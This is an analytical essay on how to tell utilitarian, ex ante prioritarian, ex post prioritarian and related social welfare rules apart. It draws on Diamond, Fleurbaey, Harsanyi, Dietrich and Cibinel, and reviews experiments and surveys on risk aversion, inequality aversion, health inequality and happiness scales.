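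An example that Peter Diamond published in 1967 separates ex ante prioritarianism from utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism. A society has one indivisible prize, worth 100 to whoever gets it. It can give the prize to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Ben. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a chance. A utilitarian is indifferent, since total welfare is 100 either way. So is an ex post prioritarian, because one person ends up with 100 and the other with 0 whatever society does. If g is the square root, an ex ante prioritarian scores giving Ann the prize at 10 and tossing the coin at 2 × √50, or 14.1, and so prefers the coin.

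This preference for the coin is incompatible with expected utility. Society is indifferent between Ann winning and Ben winning, so under expected utility a lottery between the two should be exactly as good as either outcome, but the ex ante prioritarian ranks the lottery above both.

Fleurbaey objects that the ex ante approach can lead a society to accept something it is certain to regret. He imagines a change in the climate that will help either the extreme latitudes or the low latitudes and hurt the other, making the distribution much worse in both cases. If nobody's expected welfare falls, the change is harmless under the ex ante approach. The same problem arises with the prize if the alternative to the coin is 40 each for certain, which scores 12.6. The ex ante prioritarian chooses the coin, which scores 14.1 ex ante, although the result will score only 10 whichever way the coin lands.

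The same reasoning may also be inconsistent over time, since once Ann has won, it seems to recommend tossing the coin again. Epstein and Segal, who favour the ex ante approach, reply that a society's decisions may depend on the past, and that one toss has already given Ben his chance.

A society that tosses the coin could be utilitarian rather than ex ante prioritarian. Broome argued that the description of how people fare can include the value of fairness. If Ben suffers an extra harm when he never had a chance, then he is better off losing the toss than being passed over, and even a utilitarian will toss the coin. To tell the two rules apart, the observer would need to know whether being passed over makes Ben's life go worse, which is a question about his welfare.

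Ex post prioritarianism has the opposite problem. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify overruling Ann and Ben when they share the same fate and no inequality can arise. This is a serious objection to egalitarianism. Parfit's prioritarian can answer it, because she does not object to inequality as such. She cares about people at a welfare of 0 because of how badly off they are, and being equal does not make them better off. But she still has to explain why Ann may not take that risk for her own sake.

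Fleurbaey's own proposal avoids both problems. For each outcome, he finds the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. With g = √, the outcome (100, 0) is as good as 25 each, because the average of 10 and 0 is 5, and 5² is 25. This rule ranks riskless outcomes exactly as the prioritarian does, and it respects unanimous preferences under risk whenever everyone is sure to end up equally well off.

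Three choices are enough to tell these rules apart if people maximise expected welfare. In the table, a shared toss gives either both people 100 or both people 0.

| Rule, with g = √ where it applies | Shared toss or 45 each | Prize to Ann or a toss for the prize | Shared toss or a toss for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Shared toss | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Ex post prioritarian | 45 each | Indifferent | Indifferent |
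| Ex ante prioritarian | Shared toss | Toss for the prize | Indifferent |
| Fleurbaey's rule | Shared toss | Indifferent | Shared toss |

Fleurbaey acknowledges that his rule makes it difficult to evaluate policies for one group separately from everyone else. Suppose a choice between a coin toss for 0 or 100 and a sure 45 affects only Ann, who prefers the toss. If the rule counts only Ann, it also picks the toss. Now include a dead ancestor whose welfare was 100. The toss leads to (100, 100) or (0, 100), which are as good as 100 each and 25 each, so its value is their average, 62.5. The sure option leads to (45, 100), which is as good as 69.8 each, so the rule now picks the sure option against Ann's wishes. An observer could look for such reversals, since the ancestor's welfare would not change the choice of a utilitarian or an ex post prioritarian.

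### Is Harsanyi's sum prioritarian?

All the predictions in the table assume that people are neutral to risk in welfare. Dietrich rejects that assumption. If people are instead equally averse to risk in welfare, the sum of their vNM utilities has the prioritarian form described above, and Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi's "utilitarian theorem" then supports prioritarianism.

For people like Ben in the previous section, Harsanyi's sum values an extra dollar for one person 16 times as much as an extra dollar for someone with four times the income. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, this is entirely because the dollar adds 16 times as much to the poorer person's welfare. Under Dietrich's assumptions, it adds only four times as much welfare, and the priority given to the poorer person accounts for another factor of four. Both accounts imply the same social choices, including choices under risk.

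This conclusion depends on people's attitudes to risk in welfare. If they liked such risk, as Dietrich's measure implies for people whose relative risk aversion is below 1, Harsanyi's sum would favour the better off. If attitudes differ from person to person, the sum applies a different function to each person's welfare. Dietrich objects that maximising the sum then tends to require transfers from people who like risk to people who avoid it, and he sees no ethical reason to reward caution.

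He would rather add up welfare itself, but then he must again choose between Harsanyi's premises. A society can add up everyone's expected welfare, which satisfies social expected utility but may overrule people who are all averse to risk. Or it can replace each person's prospect with the sure level of welfare that she finds equally good, and add up those levels. This respects ex ante Pareto but violates social expected utility.

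Dietrich suggests a third possibility, risk-impartial utilitarianism. Without risk, society ranks outcomes by total welfare. With risk, it averages its members' risk attitudes (the numbers r from the previous section) and applies that average to total welfare. This satisfies social expected utility without forcing risk neutrality on cautious people.

It can still overrule them, though. Suppose Ann and Ben both have r = −1 and face the same coin toss, which gives them both a welfare of 0 or both a welfare of 1. Each finds the toss as good as 0.38 for certain. Society applies r = −1 to their total welfare, which is 0 or 2, and finds the toss as good as a certain total of 0.57, or 0.28 each. If the alternative is a certain 0.33 each, Ann and Ben both want the toss but society refuses it. If ten such people shared the toss, society would accept as little as 0.07 each instead. Society is more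 cautious because the total varies more than any one person's welfare. Applying r to average welfare would remove this extra caution in this example.

This gives the observer another utilitarian explanation for a society that is more cautious than its members. She can distinguish it from ex post prioritarianism by offering society a choice between the shared toss and a toss for a single prize worth 1. The risk-impartial utilitarian prefers the toss for the single prize because it fixes total welfare at 1, while the ex post prioritarian is indifferent. Fleurbaey's rule favours the shared toss.

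### Priority based on attitudes to risk

Cibinel uses a similar choice to argue that a society that respects people's attitudes to risk cannot rank outcomes by welfare alone. One policy gives welfare levels of (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with probability ½. The other gives (5, 5) for certain.

1. Suppose both people like risk in welfare and prefer the gamble. By ex ante Pareto, the gamble is better.
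2. A policy can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better. The outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, so both must be better than (5, 5).
3. Now suppose both people are averse to risk and prefer the sure policy. By the same reasoning, (5, 5) is better than (10, 0).

The welfare levels are the same in both cases, but the ranking reverses. An aggregation rule, as defined at the start, ranks outcomes by people's welfare alone, so a society that accepted Cibinel's premises whatever its members' attitudes to risk would have no such rule for an observer to identify. Its rule would also depend on those attitudes.

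Cibinel has since defended a rule of this kind, which he calls the Risk-Priority View. Society adds up people's vNM utilities, and each person's vNM utility is a function of her welfare that reflects her own attitude to risk. The formula is the same as Harsanyi's sum, but the view treats welfare as a separate quantity that can be compared between people. Suppose Ann likes risk and has a vNM utility of w²/50, while Ben avoids it and has 10√w. On these scales, an extra unit of welfare adds the same amount to either person's utility at a welfare of 25. In the table, nobody faces any risk.

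| Circumstances | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Bad | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Good | 100 | 75 | 286.6 |
| Good | 75 | 100 | 212.5 |

It is better that Ben has the higher welfare in bad circumstances and that Ann has it in good ones. This violates anonymity, which both utilitarians and prioritarians accept. In his 2024 paper, Cibinel himself described attitudes to risk as intuitively irrelevant when there is no risk.

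His defence is that Ann and Ben would both agree in advance to follow the Risk-Priority View. Suppose good and bad circumstances are equally likely. If society always tosses a coin to decide who does better, each of them has an equal chance of 0, 25, 75 and 100. If it follows the Risk-Priority View, Ann gets 0 or 100 and Ben gets 25 or 75. Each person's expected welfare is 50 either way, but the Risk-Priority View gives Ann more risk, which she likes, and Ben less.

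This agreement depends on the odds. If the probability of bad circumstances were above 87.5 percent, Ann would prefer the coin, because she would be giving up too much for a small chance of 100. The Risk-Priority View would still favour Ben whenever circumstances were bad. A defender of the view could ask people to agree before they knew anything about the odds, but Ann could fairly reply that the actual odds are the ones she faces.

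The view also needs a scale for comparing one person's vNM utility with another's. Matching the slopes at 25 was only one option, and multiplying Ben's function by 10 would have given him priority in good circumstances too. An observer who knew people's welfare could test the view by swapping the positions of a cautious person and a bold one in a choice without risk. Without that knowledge, she could not tell whether a society favoured Ben because he is cautious, because it gave him extra weight, or because it thought he gained more from the same income.

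### Whether there is another quantity to sum

These reinterpretations presuppose that welfare has a size independent of how people rank prospects. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Broome calls the worry that vNM utilities might not measure well-being "the standard objection" to Harsanyi. Broome, Greaves and the philosopher David McCarthy all question the distinction behind this objection, replying that nobody has specified a quantity of welfare independent of such rankings. Their reply is weaker now than when Harsanyi and Sen were arguing, because Dietrich has proposed a specific alternative to vNM utility that uses the same evidence.

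If Broome, Greaves and McCarthy are right, the observer can ignore the cases in which people avoid or seek risk in their welfare, because nothing would count as either attitude. Society's choice about the shared toss would then be much more informative. If the earlier conditions about beliefs and interests hold, a society that always followed people's unanimous preferences and maximised expected utility would be adding up their welfare, though perhaps with unequal weights. This result would come from a decision about what "welfare" means, since the observed choices would be the same as before.

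Prioritarianism would remain possible. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, asks how much room Broome's version of the theorem leaves for it. An ex post prioritarian can accept that vNM utility measures welfare, apply g to it, and reject ex ante Pareto. She then disagrees with the utilitarian about the shared toss, because she is more cautious on people's behalf than they are for themselves.

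## Experiments that compare risk aversion with inequality aversion

Experimenters look for priority to the worse off by measuring how averse a participant is to risk in her own income and how averse she is to inequality in other people's incomes. If she is more averse to inequality than to risk, they attribute the difference to the priority function g.

Suppose a participant is indifferent between 22,500 for certain and a coin toss between 10,000 and 40,000, so her relative risk aversion is 0.5. She also thinks it equally good for two strangers to have 21,200 each or for one to have 10,000 and the other 40,000, which corresponds to a social aversion η of 0.75. If ρ is 0.5, the elasticity formula gives 1 − 0.75 = (1 − 0.5)(1 − γ), so γ is 0.5.

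Her risk aversion equals ρ only under Bernoulli's hypothesis that vNM utility measures welfare. If her welfare were proportional to income, γ would be 0.75. If it were logarithmic in income, as Dietrich's assumptions imply, her answer about the strangers would mean that she gives a unit of welfare less weight when it goes to the worse-off one. The experimenter also needs precise answers, because a participant with the same risk aversion who gave no priority to the worse off would have answered 22,500 to the second question, only 1,300 more than she did.

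### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Many of these experiments borrow a thought experiment that Harsanyi published in 1953, two years before his aggregation theorem. An impartial observer ranks societies as if she had an equal chance of being each of their members, with that member's circumstances and tastes. If her preferences between these lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she ranks societies of n people by

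(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n,

where Uᵢ is the utility she attaches to being person i. Harsanyi treated this ranking as a moral judgement, because an observer who might turn out to be anyone has no reason to favour herself. Rawls also imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society, but he gave them no probabilities.

Behind the veil of ignorance, a selfish person can make the same choices as someone with views about distribution. Ann, who is selfish and has vNM utility ln x, is indifferent between 20,000 for certain and a coin toss between 10,000 and 40,000. If she is equally likely to be either member of a two-person society, she is therefore indifferent between one where both have 20,000 and one where one has 10,000 and the other 40,000. She would give the same answer if the other member did not exist. An experimenter who read her choice as a view about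 inequality would be mistaking her attitude to risk for that view.

Someone can also reject Harsanyi's step from prudence to morality. If Ann takes a gamble and loses, she at least had a chance of winning, but if a society takes money from one person to give a larger sum to another, the person who loses had no such chance. A prioritarian may accept that Ann should take a gamble for her own sake and still refuse to impose the corresponding distribution on two people. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the equal chance of being either person is what makes the judgement impartial. An experiment can show whether people treat the two choices alike, but it cannot decide which side is right.

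### Choices behind the veil

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, measured risk aversion with choices between lotteries and inequality aversion with choices between imagined societies. Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, an extra dollar would therefore add four to eight times as much welfare if it went to someone with half the income, so a utilitarian would already favour a good deal of redistribution. Most people were also willing to give up some income to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality.

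That willingness to pay is evidence that people care about more than their own income, but it does not measure γ. Someone might prefer an equal society because she expects it to have less crime or envy. Inequality would then lower people's welfare directly, and a utilitarian would count the loss. The model that Carlsson and colleagues used also allows social welfare to fall when a very rich person gets richer, even if nobody else loses income. A prioritarian would reject this unless the extra income made someone's life worse.

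Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, tried to control for each person's risk attitude by having them make paired choices. They paid 92 students at Xiamen University according to their decisions. In one problem, a student chose how much money would go to a Rich position and how much to a Poor one, knowing that she and another participant were equally likely to occupy either. In the matching problem, she chose from the same amounts, but as prizes in a coin toss that affected only her. Each student completed 40 pairs of problems, which varied the budget and the cost of giving to the Poor position.

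For example, suppose each unit given to the Poor position takes two units from the Rich position, and the budget allows either 60 for Rich and nothing for Poor or 20 for each. In the coin toss, a student with logarithmic utility would choose 15 for Poor and 30 for Rich. If she behaved the same way across budgets, Heufer and colleagues would classify her as follows.

| Choice behind the veil (Poor, Rich) | Total | Classification |
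|---|---|---|
| 18, 24 | 42 | Equity preferring |
| 15, 30 | 45 | Egoist |
| 10, 40 | 50 | Efficiency preferring |

On average, the students gave almost exactly as much to the Poor position as to the bad outcome of the coin toss. The average alone would have missed their concern for distribution, which Heufer and colleagues found by comparing each student's two sets of choices. They classified 33 percent of the students as equity preferring, 28 percent as efficiency preferring and 17 percent as egoists. The other 22 percent chose differently in the two settings but were not consistently more cautious in either. The groups made similar choices in the coin tosses, so a student's caution with her own money did not help to predict her type.

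The same averaging problem affects an earlier experiment that Heufer and colleagues describe. In 2012 Frignani and Ponti assigned some participants to choose behind a veil and others to choose between lotteries. The two groups' estimated aversion was similar, so the researchers concluded that risk attitude largely determined choices behind the veil. Because no participant made both kinds of choice, opposite differences between individuals could have cancelled out in the group averages.

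The label "egoist" may be wrong for some of the 17 percent. If a student assumes that the other participant has the same utility function as she does, adding up their utilities gives the same ranking as her own expected utility from the coin toss. A follower of Harsanyi who assumes this would therefore make the same choices as someone who ignored the other person. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the efficiency-preferring students are not utilitarians, because they maximise something closer to total money, which gives a unit of welfare less weight when it goes to the Poor position.

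The equity-preferring students are not necessarily prioritarians either. They might dislike the gap between the two positions rather than care especially about how badly off the Poor person is. With only two people, an experimenter cannot distinguish a rank-dependent rule from a prioritarian one by changing an unaffected third person's income and checking whether preferences reverse.

### The chooser's own stake

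In Heufer and colleagues' design, the student's own money is at stake in both problems. If her choice behind the veil is a compromise between the gamble she wants for herself and the distribution she thinks best, the difference between her two choices understates her concern about distribution. An experimenter can remove this self-interest by making her a disinterested planner, who chooses for others for a fixed payment.

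Heufer and colleagues report that changing people's role affects their choices. In experiments by Traub and others, participants ranked 12 income distributions for a society of five, once as planners and once as members who did not know their position. On average, participants favoured equality more as planners, but some shifted the other way and about a quarter did not change. When Hong and colleagues paid planners a fixed amount to divide money between two other people, so they had no stake in the division, about 60 percent still put efficiency ahead of equality.

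Another worry is that people are more careful with other people's money, whatever they think about inequality. To test this, studies ask participants to choose lotteries for themselves alone and then lotteries whose result they share with someone else. Since both people win or lose together, no inequality can arise. According to Heufer and colleagues, most such studies find no difference in risk aversion when the lotteries involve only gains, though at least two do. Extra caution could therefore explain the results for the equity-preferring students, but not for the efficiency-preferring students.

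### Health and length of life

Health researchers often ask respondents to choose between programmes that add healthy years to the lives of different groups. The choices don't involve income, and respondents usually have little personal stake in them.

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, used this method in an online survey of American adults under 70. They told respondents that the poorest fifth of people could expect 58 healthy years and the richest fifth 72. In all seven questions, Programme A added 3 years for the poorest and 7 for the richest. Programme B added 3 years for the richest in every question, but its benefit to the poorest fell from 8 years to 2 over the series.

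| Years B adds for the poorest | Change for the poorest if B replaces A | Change for the richest if B replaces A | Who could choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +5 | −4 | Someone who only adds up years |
| 6 | +3 | −4 | A mild prioritarian |
| 4 | +1 | −4 | A strong prioritarian |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | Someone who objects to the gap itself |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | Someone who would make both groups worse off to narrow the gap |

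The median respondent switched from B to A between the third and fourth of these rows, which implies that she valued a healthy year for the poorest fifth six to seven times as much as one for the richest. But few people were close to the median. About 41 percent were strict egalitarians, who chose B even when it did nothing extra for the poorest, and 33 percent favoured the richest. Another 21 percent were prioritarians with a finite weight, and just over 1 percent maximised total health.

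These shares come from only 440 of the 965 respondents, because the other 525 gave patterns of answers that fitted none of the categories. Of the 440, 154 chose B in every question and 132 chose A in every question. Some of these 286 may have had extreme views, but inattentive respondents who clicked the same option each time would look identical. The survey company excluded the fastest 5 percent, which would catch only some of the inattentive respondents. The median is less sensitive than the shares to this problem, since it would stay in the same category if all 286 were left out.

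The result also resembles an earlier one from England, where Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) surveyed 244 people for *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*. The median respondent there also gave the poorest fifth six to seven times as much weight. Atkinson's inequality aversion parameter was 10.95 in England and 9.1 in the United States. The English questionnaire described a gap of 12 healthy years instead of 14, and a smaller gap requires a larger parameter to produce the same weight.

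Analysts should not apply these parameters to income. The two American groups differ by only about 24 percent in healthy years, so it takes a parameter of 9.1 to value a year for one group around seven times as much as a year for the other. Applied to income, the same parameter would value an extra dollar more than 500 times as much for one person as for another with twice the income, which nobody in the survey endorsed.

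The analyst can treat the health parameter as γ only by assuming that a healthy year adds the same welfare to anyone's life and that respondents cared only about health. The second assumption is doubtful because the groups also differed in income. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviews 15 British studies, 11 of which support an aversion to inequality in life expectancy. The aversion was stronger when researchers described the groups as socioeconomic than when they gave them neutral labels. A prioritarian can defend this difference, because a poor person with bad health is worse off overall than a rich person with the same health. But the respondents may equally have thought that health inequalities between classes are unjust, or that the rich can look after themselves.

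None of these surveys measures risk aversion. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Inequality and risk aversion in health and income*, measured both risk and inequality aversion by interviewing a representative sample of the public about hypothetical losses. For health, risk aversion was stronger than inequality aversion, the opposite of what someone looking for evidence of priority to the worse off would expect. For income, they could not reject that the two were equal. The income result is less secure than the health result, because they reported a difference for income in a later draft.

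### Fair chances and fair outcomes

When a choice exposes other people to risk, a participant may care about whether their chances are equal, whether their outcomes are equal, or both. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen's *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth* separated these concerns in an experiment with a large representative sample. Suppose two recipients can each win a prize. The risk is collective if they win or lose together. Their outcomes are unequal ex post if exactly one wins, and their chances are unequal ex ante if one has better odds. An experimenter can isolate each concern by varying only one of these features and seeing whether participants choose differently. For gains in health and wealth, participants were on average averse to both risk and inequality.

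Attema, L’haridon and van de Kuilen (2026), in *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*, repeated the design with a representative Dutch panel whose members allocated outcomes to two anonymous recipients. Inequality aversion was again common, and risk aversion was again weaker for losses than for gains. When a statistical model sorted participants into groups, the utilitarian group was the largest, followed by the ex post group and the ex ante group. This is compatible with widespread inequality aversion, since a utilitarian with a concave v also prefers to divide money equally.

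Individuals' answers in the two rounds were positively but only modestly correlated. An experimenter can therefore describe the pattern in a population more confidently than she can assign a rule to any one person.

Some people seem to care about both ex ante and ex post inequality. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, placed participants in four decision environments designed to separate attitudes to risk from altruism and from attitudes to each kind of inequality. Most participants changed how much risk they took because of how unequal the outcomes would be, and most also tried to equalise chances. For these people, extra caution in a social setting reflects a mixture of motives, so converting it into a single γ will misdescribe their preferences.

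People also care about what caused an inequality. *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution* (Kölle, Soraperra and Sutter, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,152 participants that compared risky investments whose success depended on chance with investments whose success depended on what another person did. Participants accepted less inequality, and redistributed much more, when another person's actions had caused it. Utilitarian and prioritarian rules cannot explain this difference if people's welfare depends only on their money. A utilitarian could explain it only by claiming that someone let down by another person is worse off than someone who was merely unlucky.

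### Hypothetical stakes and units of welfare

Heufer and colleagues could pay their students because the sums were small. Researchers cannot give survey respondents a different society or 14 more years of healthy life, so much of the evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, defend such questions by noting that people who gave more cautious answers about hypothetical jobs in an earlier American survey were less likely to smoke or hold risky assets. This shows that the answers contain information about how people differ, but it gives much less support to the exact level of anyone's aversion, and it concerns risk rather than inequality.

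Kimball and colleagues also found a clear framing effect. They used answers from 278 Americans in 2005, 207 of whom answered again six months later, to questions comparing two families, one with twice the income of the other. When the poorer family had the respondent's own income, the mean estimate of curvature was 2.99, which implies that a dollar was worth about eight times as much to the poorer family as to the richer one. When the richer family had the respondent's income, the mean estimate was 2.28, which implies a ratio of about five. Respondents apparently gave extra weight to whichever family resembled their own.

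Better questions might reduce such problems. *Measuring Hearts and Minds* (Epper and Mitrouchev, 2025) presents a validated set of survey questions on inequality aversion, which would at least make surveys easier to compare. However, it defines inequality aversion as a dislike of unequal outcomes, which a prioritarian in Parfit's sense need not have.

An experimenter could avoid assumptions about income or health by describing outcomes directly in units of welfare, but participants may not understand these units as intended. Greene and Baron found that their subjects treated utility ratings as if utility itself had diminishing value. Similarly, when choosing between gambles, their subjects were averse to risk in utility as well as in money. If treating utility this way is a mistake, as Greene and Baron think, a survey that asks about the value of an extra unit of welfare will show priority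 for the worse off even among people who would, on reflection, simply add welfare up.

One reply is to present both gambles and distributions in units of welfare and test whether people are more averse to inequality than to risk. A misunderstanding that affected both equally would cancel out. But a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret. Dietrich allows people to be averse to risk in welfare without making a mistake, so someone with a sincere priority function and an equally strong aversion to risk would also show no difference.

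### Which utility function to subtract

In their question about the two families, Kimball and colleagues asked which sum would "make a bigger difference", $1,000 to the poorer family or a larger amount to the richer one. They wanted to know how inequality averse respondents would be if those respondents were utilitarians. Taken literally, the answers are judgements about how much each sum would increase a family's welfare, so they estimate ρ rather than η. This is close to the test proposed earlier for comparing Bernoulli's hypothesis with Dietrich's assumptions, except that respondents judged the families' welfare rather than their own.

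The answers fit neither Bernoulli's hypothesis nor Dietrich's assumptions very well. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the curvature implied by respondents' answers about the families should match the curvature implied by their choices between a safe job and a risky one. The median was between 2 and 3 for the families but about 5 for jobs that might double the respondent's income or cut it sharply. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3, and close to zero for one pair of questions, though Kimball and colleagues call these correlations imprecise. Under Dietrich's assumptions, everyone with constant relative risk aversion has logarithmic welfare, so the curvature for the families should have been 1. But respondents' aversion was much higher for smaller risks, so constant relative risk aversion does not describe them well.

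Kimball and colleagues also asked respondents when they would prefer to pay for a necessary purchase if their income would either stay the same or double within a year. People whose welfare gain from an extra dollar falls quickly as their income rises should be keen to delay payment until they are richer. The median curvature implied by these answers was only 0.6, and the estimates were almost unrelated to those from the other questions.

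An analyst's choice among these measures can reverse her conclusion about priority. Suppose a participant, like Stern, wants the social value of a dollar to be inversely proportional to the square of income, so that a dollar counts four times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. The last column gives the weight the participant must place on each unit of the poorer person's welfare, relative to the richer person's.

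| Source of ρ | Median curvature | Extra welfare from a dollar, poorer relative to richer | Implied weight on the poorer person's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying now or later | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| What money means to two families | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 0.5 |
| Safe or risky job, large stakes | About 5 | About 32 | About 0.13 |

Her view about distribution is the same in every row, but she is a prioritarian in the first row, and in the last she gives a unit of the poorer person's welfare about an eighth of the weight. The same problem arises beyond this one survey. Paraschiv and her co-authors measured utility under risk and utility over time in two experiments, and found that the two were uncorrelated and that utility under risk was more curved. The two curves would have had the same shape if people had used a single welfare function for both kinds of choice, maximising expected welfare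 under risk and adding up welfare over time.

Defenders of Bernoulli's hypothesis can argue that impatience or a dislike of debt distorts choices about time, and critics can argue that fear of loss distorts choices about risk. Both arguments are plausible, so an analyst would need a measure of welfare that relied on neither kind of choice to decide which curve to subtract. Heufer and colleagues' main finding does not depend on this decision, because they compare how the same students treat the same sums with and without another person present. That comparison requires a welfare function only to convert the difference into a value of γ.

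## Whether self-reported well-being supplies the missing scale

Surveys of life satisfaction seem to offer a measure of welfare that does not rely on gambles or choices about when to pay. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10, an observer can plot the ratings against income and treat the curve as v. Once v is known, the observer can infer g from the society's choices between income distributions.

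Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated this curve from six surveys that covered over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They compared people aged 30 to 55, adjusted for age, sex, education, marriage and work, and left out people whose incomes were unusually high or low for their circumstances. Their estimate of ρ was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The estimates for each survey fell between 1.19 and 1.34, whereas estimates from choices under risk range from 0 to 10 or more.

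With ρ = 1.26, an extra dollar adds about 5.7 times as much to a poorer person's welfare as to that of someone with four times the income. The earlier society with η = 1.5 values the dollar eight times as much when it goes to the poorer person. It would therefore give each unit of that person's welfare about 1.4 times the weight of the richer person's, which would make it mildly prioritarian.

### The reporting function

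A rating is an answer to a question about welfare, and people may not use the scale evenly. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, uses the term "reporting function" for the function r that turns a person's actual happiness into her answer. The survey therefore shows r(v(x)) rather than v(x). If R is the rating, then

R″ = r″ × (v′)² + r′ × v″.

Ratings that level off as income rises may mean that v″ is negative, r″ is negative, or both. For example, extra income might add the same amount of happiness at every income level, while people are reluctant to rate themselves near the top of the scale. A finer scale would not help, because the reluctance would be the same even if people could give any number.

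In the German survey that Layard and colleagues used, quadrupling someone's income is associated with a rise of about one point in self-reported well-being. The table shows ratings with this slope and three accounts of the welfare they reflect.

| | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Logarithmic welfare, r(w) = w | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
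| Square-root welfare, r(w) = 6 + log₂ w | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Linear welfare, r(w) = 6 + ½ log₂ w | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The earlier society that was indifferent between incomes of (20,000, 20,000) and (10,000, 40,000) is utilitarian under the first account and prioritarian under the other two. The observer hoped to use the ratings to separate v from g, but she must first separate v from r.

### Looking for r in the ratings

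Layard and colleagues knew about this problem and looked for curvature in r. In the German survey, which questioned the same people every year, they measured how far each rating was from the one their model predicted. These errors were smaller among people with higher ratings. If the errors are equally large everywhere in units of true welfare, each point near the top of the scale must represent more welfare. Correcting for this lowered their estimate of ρ from 1.26 to 1.24.

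That correction looks too small. Under their formula, it should equal the rate at which the errors shrink (15.3 percent per point) times the number of points ratings rise when log income rises by one. They report rises of 0.36 to 0.7 points for Germany, which would make the correction about 0.06 to 0.11. Another of their tests gives 0.09 for Germany. Even the largest of these corrections leaves ρ above 1. They say r matters so little because ordinary differences in income move people only a short way along the scale.

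The test depends on an assumption that cannot be checked with survey data. Layard and colleagues assume that income and other influences contribute separately and additively to welfare, and they say that the curvature cannot be identified without some such assumption. Suppose an illness lowers people's ratings by half a point whatever their income. If welfare is logarithmic, as in the table's first account, the illness lowers everyone's welfare by the same amount. If welfare is linear, the illness halves it, a loss of 0.5 units at an income of 10,000 and 4 units at 80,000. Someone might reject linear welfare because she finds it absurd that an illness is eight times as bad for the richer person, but that reason comes from her own view of illness.

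Experimenters can study r directly when they can measure what people are rating. Oswald asked 219 students at Warwick University to mark on a line how tall they felt relative to others of their gender, and then measured their heights. Within each gender, he could not reject a straight-line relationship between rating and height. In an older experiment that Layard and colleagues describe, people rated the length of noises from 1 to 7, and their ratings levelled off as the noises got longer. The two results differ, and neither shows how people rate their own lives.

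### Results that depend on the scale

If r can have any increasing shape, it may be unclear even which of two groups is happier on average. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this is nearly always the case when people choose among a few ordered answers. Their 2016 draft gives an example with two groups. The last two columns assume that happiness is normally distributed in each group, with the boundaries between answers at 0 and 1.

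| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Group B has the higher mean, but its members' happiness also varies more, so its least happy 13 percent are worse off than the least happy 13 percent of Group A. An analyst can therefore reverse the ranking of the means by stretching the bottom of the scale. If she replaces each happiness level X with −e^(−cX), everyone stays in the same order and the new values fit the answers equally well. Group A then has the higher mean if c is above about 1.75. At that value, a small gain at the boundary between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" counts almost six times as much as the same gain at the boundary between "pretty happy" and "very happy".

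Mirrlees used a function of this form for social welfare, so stretching the scale can mean two things. An analyst might think unhappy people are much worse off than their answers suggest, or she might accept the original numbers as welfare and give priority to the worse off. Both interpretations produce the same ranking of groups, but Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) insist on distinguishing them in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* because only the second is a moral claim.

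In their 2018 appendix, Bond and Lang reexamine nine well-known findings, including the harm of unemployment relative to inflation in Europe. If happiness is normally distributed, one percentage point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation. The figure falls to 1.00 if the analyst moderately stretches the top of the scale, and rises to 2.06 if she stretches the bottom to the same degree. They suggest that unemployment mainly affects people who are already unhappy, so its harm depends on how much those people's losses count. A government that accepted two points of inflation to avoid one point of unemployment could be utilitarian on one scale and prioritarian on another.

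### How uneven the scale is likely to be

Kaiser and Vendrik reply that an analyst cannot reverse every result by giving the answers new numbers. If unemployment increases the share of people at or below every point on the scale, average happiness falls whatever numbers are used, as long as higher answers get higher numbers. A reversal is possible only if the effect on these shares has different signs at different points on the scale.

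In the United States between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as average income rose. With equally spaced answers, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". In German data with an 11-point scale, Kaiser and Vendrik found that reversing the direction of a result by changing the spacing was impossible or implausible for almost every variable they studied. Their method treats people who choose the same answer as equally happy on average. Bond and Lang allow happiness to vary within an answer, which permits more reversals but requires assumptions about differences in happiness that the survey does not record.

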